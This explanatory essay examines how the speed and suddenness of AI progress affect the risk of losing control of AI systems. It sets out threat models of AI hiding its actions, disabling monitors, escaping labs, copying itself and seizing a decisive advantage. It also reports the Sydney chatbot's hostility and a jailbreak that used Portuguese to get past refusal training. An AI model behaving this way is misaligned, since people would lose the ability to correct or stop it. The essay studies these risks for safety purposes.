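# How Fast or Sudden AI Progress Changes the Risk of Losing Control

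## What loss of control means, and how timelines, speed and jumps differ

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers who take this possibility seriously tend to agree on roughly what kind of system could cause it, one far more capable than any person, but they disagree about how AI would get there. Some expect capabilities to climb steadily, while others expect a jump. Some think the dangerous level is a few years away, others several decades. If the resulting system is the same either way, it isn't obvious that the route should change how worried one is.

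It could, because the risk depends on two things that both move: what AI systems can do, and what people can do to keep them in check. A paper on civilisational risk, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), expresses this as a gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the systems and $C_{\text{control}}$ the capability of the safeguards, both measured on one imagined scale. In an invented example, AI climbs from 40 to 100, while safeguards start at 50 and improve by 5 points a year. If the climb takes twelve years, the safeguards finish at 110, ahead by 10. If AI reaches the same level in two years, the safeguards finish at 60, behind by 40.

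That calculation assumes its conclusion, because it lets safeguards improve with time alone. If they instead improve only when researchers have strong AI systems to study and work with, $C_{\text{control}}$ depends on $C_{\text{AI}}$ and hardly at all on $t$. A twelve-year climb and a two-year climb then end with about the same gap, and going slowly helps very little. Much of the disagreement about paths is over which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between kinds of safeguards. The gap can also grow without a jump, because it widens whenever capability rises faster than control, though a widening gap can still be small.

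### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a little looser, requiring only that there be no clear path to regaining control.

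The Singapore definition also covers two different kinds of loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems work against the people overseeing them, for instance by hiding what they do or disabling a monitor. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that don't resist them, because the AI does the job well and competitors are doing the same. Eventually the decisions become too complex or too opaque for anyone to check. Most of the argument about sudden progress concerns the active kind.

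Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that official texts differ on how severe and permanent harm must be to count as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, while the *International AI Safety Report* leaves almost none. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started), then sorted the results into three degrees. A *deviation* does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

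These degrees matter for any argument about speed because developers can find and fix the fault after a deviation, so a world that has had many deviations may be better prepared for what comes next. Nobody learns anything from strict loss of control. Much of the disagreement about paths is therefore about whether the small failures come before the large one, and how long before.

Losing control also differs from a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also keep a badly aligned one in check with enough monitoring and restriction. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere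 that gives it the opportunity. The opening question holds final capability fixed, but the path to that capability can still affect the system's propensity, by shaping its aims, and its opportunity, through how much access people have given it by then and how well they have prepared.

There is little direct evidence on active loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded nineteen studies on eight properties a system would need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to new machines. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of the odds. Six of the eight properties received that grade. Evidence on self-copying was mixed, and evidence on situational awareness (a model's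 knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) leaned slightly against. The recurring weakness was that the tests used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use.

That review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its evidence trails the systems people now use. Uuk and colleagues also doubt that anyone could responsibly run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. If they are right, no experiment will settle how worried to be, and people will have to rely on trends and theory, both of which involve the path of AI progress.

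### How a model comes to have aims nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system in stages rather than writing rules for its behaviour. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The network consists of many connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. When the examples are text, the network predicts what comes next, and after each error the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network would have done slightly better. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers track progress with the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about the world but has not been trained for a particular task.

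Developers then train the model further to make it useful. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward outputs they like and penalise those they don't, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can do so, because a proof or a program either works or doesn't. Developers also train models to reason in writing before they answer. People and other models can read this *chain of thought* to look for plans the developers would not like. Finally, developers add software that lets the model browse, run code and keep notes. This makes it an *agent*, which can work toward a goal over many steps with little supervision.

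Developers control the reward and the training examples, which are stand-ins for the goal they intend, but they never install that goal itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways these stand-ins can fail.

*Goal misspecification* means rewarding an AI system for the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on human evaluators' feedback about the systems' answers. The evaluators meant to reward correct answers but rewarded answers that seemed correct, so the systems got better at convincing them that an answer was correct without getting better at producing correct answers.

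*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

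Neither fault shows up in the training scores. Someone who tests the coin agent only on levels with the coin in its usual place will find nothing wrong with it. Developers catch such faults by trying a model in new situations, seeing it misbehave, and training it again. This process takes time, and it works only if the misbehaviour appears while the model is still too weak to do much harm. The speed and suddenness of progress therefore seem important, at least to people who expect this process to catch and fix most faults.

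### Sixty years of argument about speed

The later debate about the speed of AI progress and the problem of control starts from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

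In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written for years about the dangers of self-improving AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length online how suddenly AI could advance. Yudkowsky argued that once an AI system can rewrite its own workings, each improvement helps it make the next. He thought the gains would either peter out quickly or accelerate sharply, which he called "FOOM", because anything in between would require a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns. Hanson doubted that one project could so quickly come to rival the productive capacity of the rest of the world.

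The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a more orderly form in 2014, in the book *Superintelligence*. A reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, give the central equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

In Bostrom's equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress by applying effort. Bostrom calls the point past which most of the effort comes from the system itself *crossover*. After that point, optimisation power grows along with the system's intelligence. The equation doesn't establish whether AI research really has such a feedback loop or how strong it might be, which are empirical questions. The notes describe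 the argument for a relatively fast takeoff as one of the most controversial in the book, and do not find it persuasive.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which shifted the argument to the years before superintelligent AI exists. Christiano held that the two camps disagreed about those years but mostly agreed about what would happen afterwards. He argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have very powerful AI, which will already have changed the world a great deal. The dangerous system would then arrive in a world that was already strange, rich and thoroughly alarmed. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a recorded exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Much of his answer amounts to saying that a technical precursor can have nearly all the same parts and still have almost none of the impact,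 just as chimpanzees have most of what human brains have but no space programme.

### Three different things to disagree about

People in these debates say "fast", "soon" and "sudden" as if the words meant about the same. They name three separate quantities.

A *timeline* is the calendar time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Two people with the same view of the technology can give timelines decades apart because they have different levels in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.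 Both medians had moved sharply earlier since the previous survey, and by early 2026 the central estimates in prediction markets were in the 2030s.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts in calendar time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The length of a takeoff also depends on where the measurement starts. In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Takeoff in this forecast lasts about four years if measured from the 20 per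 cent point, but a year or less if measured from human level, as Bostrom did.

A *discontinuity*, or jump, is a gain that arrives far ahead of the previous trend. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If a score has been rising by 5 points a year and one new system adds 50, the jump is ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten robust jumps of more than a century from the history of technology.

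This measure requires someone to judge what the earlier trend was. If a quantity has been doubling every year, it makes sense to count doublings, so a thousandfold gain is about ten years of progress. A straight line drawn through the same data would make the jump look far larger. AI Impacts also excludes cases where a metric rises from zero for the first time, since the measure would count the first unit as infinitely many years of progress. The size of a jump also depends on how fast progress already was. Those 50 points are ten years of progress on a trend of 5 points a year, but only two years on a trend of 25. When progress is already very fast, an enormous advance can therefore count as only a small jump.

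Timeline and suddenness can combine in any way. The made-up figures below only illustrate the four main cases, as seen from the end of 2026.

| Case | AI reaches human level | Takeoff lasts | Largest jump, in years of earlier progress | Bostrom's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and smooth | 2030 | 8 years | less than 1 | moderate |
| Soon and sudden | 2029 | 2 days | 15 | fast |
| Late and smooth | 2065 | 30 years | less than 1 | slow |
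| Late and sudden | 2065 | 2 days | 40 | fast |

In the soon-and-smooth case, each year's systems are recognisably better versions of last year's. People get some warning of human-level AI, though not much, and it then pulls ahead of them over most of a decade. In the soon-and-sudden case, the trend looks much the same until 2029, when one company tries a new training method and within a week has a system no one else can match.

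Progress might be late and smooth if chips, electricity or ideas became steadily harder to come by. A person could then spend a whole career on the safety of nearly-human-level systems. The late-and-sudden case also starts slowly, with methods stalling for decades, but computers keep getting cheaper and more numerous. Then somebody finds the missing idea and runs it on all of them at once. A stock of computing power that existing methods can't exploit is called an *overhang*. The jump in the last row is so large partly because the trend before it was nearly flat.

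The word "sudden" in those labels still mixes up speed and jumps. A takeoff can be very fast without a jump. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on the slope is only a little higher than its neighbours. A slow takeoff can also include a big jump. For example, a new method might carry AI ten years ahead of trend in one step, to the level of a competent office worker, and thirty years of slow improvement might follow. Jumps matter most for estimating how much warning there will be, while takeoff speed matters more for estimating how long people will have to respond to human-level AI.

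Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, but they may still be linked. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many at the company thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest. A later takeoff that was just as slow would leave more time beforehand, so this preference makes sense only if the timeline affects the takeoff. Altman wrote that shorter timelines make a slow takeoff more likely because they leave less of a computing overhang, and that coordination also seemed easier if AGI came soon. The argument for short timelines therefore depends mainly on slow takeoff being safer and on waiting making it less likely.

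### Measuring takeoff by what the economy does

Bostrom's classes depend on when AI reaches human level, and people are unlikely to agree on the date. Christiano wanted a test that observers could apply without settling that question. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently takes more than two decades to double, so either doubling would be extraordinarily fast.

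The test is demanding in some places and lax in others. In one hard case, human output stays at 100 units a year, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
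| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output follows one regular trend with no jumps, and anyone who plotted it in year 1 could have predicted year 5. The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the four years before that, output grew from 101.2 to 200, a factor of 1.98. The "slow" test requires a factor of 2, so this growth fails by just over 1%, even though it is smooth.

This failure is too narrow to carry much weight, because small changes reverse it. If human output grew by even half a per cent a year, the four-year factor would be just above 2 and the same takeoff would count as slow. If people and AI systems made each other more productive, so that together they produced more than the sum of the two columns, output would start climbing earlier and the test would be easier to pass. The growth rate of AI output matters far more. If AI output multiplied by 2.5 a year instead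 of 3, the economy would grow about 2.9-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which is comfortably slow. If AI output quadrupled each year, the economy would grow only 1.5-fold in those four years. In this simple model, then, the result depends on whether AI output grows more or less than threefold a year. That is a reasonable measure of speed, but it doesn't measure jumps. Christiano later raised the probability of a "fast" result from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50, while placing nearly all of that probability in worlds close to the boundary.

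History also helps show where the line falls. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, searched estimates of gross world product for cases where output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, apparently with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records from that far back are sparse. The Industrial Revolution doesn't meet the test. A takeoff could be as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution, happen within a few years, and still be slow in Christiano's sense, which is one reason "slow" misleads people who take it to mean "gentle".

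Yudkowsky was happy to bet against a slow takeoff on this definition, but he thought the definition missed the point. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, the outcome he thinks most likely is that world output grows at about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone. Growth stays steady because adoption is slow and regulated. Yudkowsky points out that people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI system that did it in an hour would change little, because design time is no longer the main obstacle. He argues that a system strong enough to get past such obstacles would be strong enough to be lethal. If so, people would get no warning from output growth, however gradually the underlying technology improved.

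Kokotajlo makes a more general argument against using economic output to track risk, one that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's scenario. He focuses instead on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, which may come well before any visible catastrophe. Certain AI capabilities speed up economic growth, but only after a delay while firms build, license and install things. The point of no return may result from other capabilities, after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and the delays similar. There is some reason to expect the opposite, because AI might pass the point of no return just by neutralising the people who could stop it, whereas it has to spread through farms, hospitals and building sites to raise world output.

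Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits the parallel is loose, but it shows that a decisive shift in power can come long before economic growth accelerates.

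Control can also be lost quickly while economic growth accelerates gradually. For example, a government might commandeer the country's computing centres and scale up existing designs until one system reaches human level, at a running cost of $10,000 per hour of thought. The system would be far too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to disarm its opponents, and the point of no return would soon pass. Growth would then accelerate gradually as costs fell, with a four-year doubling well before any one-year doubling. Christiano's test would classify this takeoff as slow, even though the outcome had been decided years earlier.

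According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not convinced and still expected output to accelerate first, partly because AI products should have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Firms could then put each generation to work in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly businesses and public agencies adopt new tools, and evidence on that can accumulate well before anyone builds a dangerous system.

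Kokotajlo would rather track the state of the world in the run-up to the point of no return. Have there been warning shots, failures bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive? Do decision-makers understand the risk? Do several groups have comparable systems, or does one have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all the others? Are the leading systems built differently enough that they won't all share the same flaw? How strange has daily life become? Nobody can read the answers off a graph of world output, but they are what people wanted to know when they first asked how fast takeoff would be. A given answer can be compatible with more than one takeoff speed.

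## Why sudden progress would make loss of control more likely

Even so, a jump would tend to make several of those answers worse. Fewer warning shots would come before the dangerous system, and one group would be more likely to end up far ahead of the rest. The argument for expecting this has four largely independent premises, so someone who thinks governments would waste any extra time can still think engineers would use it well.

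### Developers learn safety by getting it wrong

Developers have learned a lot about how to make AI behave well from cases where it behaved badly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and went into a jealous tirade when that failed. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers now have techniques that handle this problem reasonably well, and that such open hostility has become extremely rare. The episode embarrassed Microsoft but did little lasting damage, which made it a good failure to learn from.

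The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* starts from the idea that people are good at building something, seeing what is wrong with it and building a better version. If they can align AI this way, they probably survive, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where something prevents this process from working. A fast takeoff is one thing that could prevent it, because the first system to make the leap would have to be aligned on the first try.

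In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) expects the remaining work on alignment to go through the same loop. He thinks the field needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, better monitoring and more faithful obedience, and that finding them will take several rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea. He thinks AI can help with these rounds but can't replace them.

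People sometimes get very hard things right on the first attempt, as they did with the moon landing. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, raises this case and explains that engineers generally manage such feats by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real thing, until they have good reason to be confident. The moon landing therefore supports the premise rather than counting against it, because the premise requires that someone has worked on something close to the task, not that anyone has already failed at the task itself.

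Researchers can also create some of the failures they need to study by training small models to misbehave on purpose. They use these "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, to measure whether a fix works. This lets them test fixes without waiting for accidents, but a model organism can't be more capable than the best model anyone has.

### A jump skips the rehearsals

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and that systems up to 20 points below that level are similar enough to dangerous ones for developers to learn what they need to know. If each new model is 5 points better than the last, developers will have four models in that range to learn from before they build a dangerous one. If each is 80 points better, there is only about a one in four chance that any model falls in the range. Otherwise, developers go straight from a system too weak for them to learn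 much from to one that is already dangerous.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan, empirical or theoretical, at some stage applies its methods beyond where anyone has had feedback. It proposes making these steps into untested conditions much smaller. On this view, a sudden jump is the same kind of step that developers take with every release, only much larger.

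Even small changes have already caused safety training to fail. In a passage that came up in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how companies in late 2022 trained language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The refusal training failed to carry over even though the model was no more capable in the unsafe case than in the safe one.

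But it might carry over more often than that, and developers might not need it to carry very far. In 2026 Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build a model as good as they are at alignment research, which can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Such a model would be near human level, so it should still resemble the systems researchers have studied.

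This is a good answer to smooth progress and a much weaker one to a jump, because the plan depends on stopping at the target. A developer whose models go from clearly worse than human researchers to far better than them never has the intermediate model that was supposed to do the work. (Barak doubts the plan for a different reason. He doesn't think current alignment is good enough to hand the job over, and meanwhile companies keep deploying AI where more is at stake.)

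A jump may also fall short of the dangerous level. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier argued that taking over the world is extremely hard and that raw intelligence may not be the limiting factor. Biological engineering, for instance, may require long series of real experiments, however clever the designer is. There could then be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't defeat everyone. If the range is wide, most jumps will land inside it, and such a jump would be a nearly ideal warning because it would be alarming but survivable.

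A jump from 10 to 90 on the imagined scale puts a model in the useful zone, but leaves so little room that another jump even a quarter the size would cross the dangerous level. The warning helps if people respond by taking smaller steps. Estimating the odds of catastrophe requires a hazard (the chance of catastrophe per step of capability) and some idea of where the dangerous level is, which nobody has measured.

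### Institutions run on calendar time

To respond to a new danger, officials have to notice it, agree that it is real, and then act. AI might speed up the paperwork, but it won't do much to help officials agree. Takeoff speed therefore matters more here than jumps in capability do, though a jump removes the early period of gradual progress when officials would have noticed the danger.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company determined that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving them. Some training and evaluation already met the new standard, but a significant number of other workloads stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety work. OpenAI noticed the problem and acted on it, which is some evidence that institutions can respond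 to sudden progress. But the capability came before much of the company's infrastructure was ready, even though OpenAI didn't need to reach agreement with any other organisation.

Governments might waste the time that slower progress would give them, and Barak suspects they would. He calls society's unreadiness the worst news in AI safety. He sees governments failing to prepare for biological threats, cyber threats and economic disruption, or to work together internationally. He grants that this unreadiness is perhaps the best argument for pausing AI, but he thinks a pause is impractical and isn't confident that governments would use it wisely, since "it is hard to overestimate government's capability for inaction". A sudden shock might even be better than slow progress, because people get used to gradual change and might never feel alarmed enough to act.

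Barak's doubt is reasonable, and it makes extra time less valuable, but losing that time would still do harm. If there is a one-in-five chance that governments would use an extra five years well, a sudden jump eliminates that chance. The shock theory has a similar limit, because a shock helps only if there is time left to respond. The jump that alarms people would therefore have to be too small to cause a loss of control itself.

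A pause is also an odd test case, because little happens during one that would force anyone to pay attention. Slow progress would keep producing incidents, and governments wouldn't be the only ones reacting to them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, and that the risk is very sensitive to how hard people try. If so, the value of an extra year depends largely on how much additional effort it would bring. Some governments might add almost none, but safety researchers would probably do more.

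### A jump can put one system out of reach

People defending against an AI system can normally use other AI systems that are about as capable. A large enough jump in capability could leave them with nothing comparable and give the new system or its developer a decisive strategic advantage.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways AI systems could be in a position to take over. A single agent might be able to do it alone, several might be able to do it by coordinating, or several might each grab power without coordinating and together disempower humanity because people couldn't contain so many at once. Sudden jumps in AI capability matter most in the single-agent case. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid ever creating an agent with this much power if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each individual system. This is harder if one agent gains power very fast, perhaps by copying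 or improving itself, or starts out far ahead.

So far, no AI developer has stayed far ahead of the others. *AI in 2025* (2025) describes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic overtaking one another all year, with others close behind. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects this to continue. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the chains of premises behind opinions voiced on a popular interview podcast. One of LeCun's premises was that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Another was that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and that this assistant will block the attempt much as a spam filter would.

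Koçak and colleagues then compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is effectively impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about forecasts and causes, including how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures.

Even if LeCun's premise is true, it may not be enough, because an advantage only has to last long enough for someone, or an AI, to use it. The same lead also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If two companies are three months apart, the leader is ahead by three months of progress at the present pace. If both start to progress ten times as fast, the leader is ahead by what would now take two and a half years, even though their release dates are still three months apart.

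The time between escapes also matters when AI agents are not coordinating. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers across one country, and later an unconnected agent does the same in another. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but if they are a few days apart, people face both at once, and perhaps others too.

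### The same reasoning with smooth progress

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, but he accepts much of the argument so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his reasoning that alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail at it many times, still be all right, and learn from their mistakes. He says this is possible because no single new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that a new model requires a great deal of capital and improves relatively slowly during training, and that AI progress has been extremely smooth.

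Expensive training, slow training and smooth progress each make loss of control less likely in a different way. If a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a misaligned model can't secretly train a far stronger successor on a few stolen servers. If training is slow, a model spends weeks or months at intermediate levels of capability, and developers can test it during that time. If progress is smooth, the finished model is only slightly better than models already in use, so competing models and the systems monitoring it are nearly as capable.

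Garriga-Alonso proposes a plan based on this, which he compares to mathematical induction. If one generation of models is aligned, it can help people supervise the next, which will be less smart than the models supervising it for most of its training and only a little smarter when finished. That generation then helps with the one after, and so on. The induction starts with Claude 3 Opus, an existing model he considers well aligned, and each step relies on the gap between generations staying small.

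If progress stopped being smooth, Garriga-Alonso would seemingly have to give up most of the plan. The older model would have to supervise a far more capable one, the earlier mistakes would have come from much weaker systems, and the rivals might have nothing comparable. People who fear sudden jumps point to these same consequences. He says it would be bad news for his view if perceived intelligence stopped improving by roughly even amounts from one model to the next. He allows for one or two larger jumps, but not for continuous acceleration.

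Allowing for two jumps seems too generous, because one is enough if it lands past the dangerous level and the lessons from earlier systems don't transfer. A view that allows two needs some other reason to think they will be harmless. The high cost of training is not a very secure reason either, because it slows progress only while better systems need bigger training runs. A new method that exploited an overhang could run on chips that companies had already paid for.

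One of Garriga-Alonso's reasons for optimism doesn't depend on capabilities rising smoothly. He thinks pretraining on human writing gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. If that understanding is also enough to make a vastly more capable system behave well, jumps are less dangerous than the four premises imply. But he would then be relying on a claim about systems nobody has tested, which his argument from smooth progress let him avoid.

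Leike agrees with the incremental part, and told Transformer that developers can evolve their safeguards along with their models. In early 2026, he also thought the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models weren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the range of things they could do, including hiding what they do, expands radically at that point. AI systems can cross a threshold like this even if their capability rises smoothly.

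### One untested trial, however AI gets there

For Yudkowsky, that crossing is what makes the problem so hard. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, he wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Many readers took this as a claim about sudden takeoff, but Yudkowsky (2026) insists that it isn't in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

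Yudkowsky argues that at some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people. Any theory of how to survive that situation, he says, has to come from experiments on systems that couldn't kill everyone, and that would realise this if they reasoned correctly. The theory then has to work on systems that could, because if it fails, nobody will be left to revise it. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call the two situations "Before" and "After". Yudkowsky compares the problem to trusting someone with money. Lending a person ten dollars won't show you whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out for themselves when stealing is worth it.

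None of this depends on speed, and Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million. It travelled continuously for eleven months, and NASA lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up slowly in weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics extremely well, but it couldn't reproduce the eleven-month flight on the ground. His other main example is France in 1940. French planners expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and more probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. The German army arrived continuously, one battalion after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the rest came through.

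Collier doesn't accept that the speed of progress is irrelevant. Even if AI progress is fast, she argues, people get more than one chance to keep control as long as it is continuous, because the systems they study along the way resemble the first dangerous one. In later comments, she made the narrower claim that the book's story needs a sharp break between the first dangerous system and everything before it, since otherwise there is no reason to say that people learn nothing from studying the earlier ones. Her critics replied that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but wouldn't gain experience with one strong enough to succeed.

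Yudkowsky and Collier are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky is asking how many tries people get, and Collier is asking how well they will have prepared. Yudkowsky seems to be right that people get only one try with any system or group of systems that really could take over. But how worried to be depends on the chance of failing that try. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical first try, in the sense that you wouldn't learn much from finding out that it was poisoned. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. With AI, the chance of failure depends partly on the path that progress takes.

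In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, alignment researcher Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks each level of capability carries some probability of a catastrophe people can't recover from, and that work done beforehand with weaker AI can change that probability substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. Other commenters similarly complained that the dispute is about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that historical analogies can't quantify this.

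A jump reduces both the time and the similarity, so Yudkowsky's argument shows that suddenness is irrelevant only if almost nothing carries over even in the smooth case. He seems to believe something close to that. To use invented numbers, someone who shares his view might put the chance of failing the trial at 97 per cent after a jump and 95 per cent after a smooth climb. An optimist who thinks that nearly everything carries over might say 4 per cent and 2 per cent, and someone in between might say 50 per cent and 20 per cent. The path makes a large difference only to the person in between, which may be why people with firm views at either end often find arguments about takeoff speed not very relevant.

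### What jumps do to the evidence

A sudden jump in capability can cause a failure directly. A record of jumps is also a reason to trust current safety tests less, even if the next release turns out to be modest. A jump that stays well short of dangerous capability causes no catastrophe, but it still shows that the trend line was a poor guide. Someone could reject all four premises above and still agree that, if progress is erratic, a test on today's model is weak evidence about next year's.

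Evaluators already rely on trends in this way. In November 2025 the evaluation organisation METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for precursors to an AI takeover, such as the ability to automate AI research. It concluded that further development over the next six months would pose low risk "if trends hold". It also said it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

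A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that an evaluator tests a model and finds that it is six months short of some dangerous ability, at the pace of progress so far. Let $M$ be this margin, in months of progress at the old pace. Let $J$ be the size of any jump, in the same units, and let $r$ be the new pace as a multiple of the old one. The number of calendar months before the margin runs out is then

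$$T = \frac{M - J}{r}$$

and if the jump is at least as big as the margin, there is no time left at all.

| After the test | Calendar time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| Progress continues at the old pace | 6 months |
| Progress runs 1.9 times as fast | 3.2 months |
| One four-month jump, then the old pace | 2 months |
| One four-month jump, then 1.9 times the old pace | 1.1 months |
| One eight-month jump | none: the new model is already 2 months past the line |

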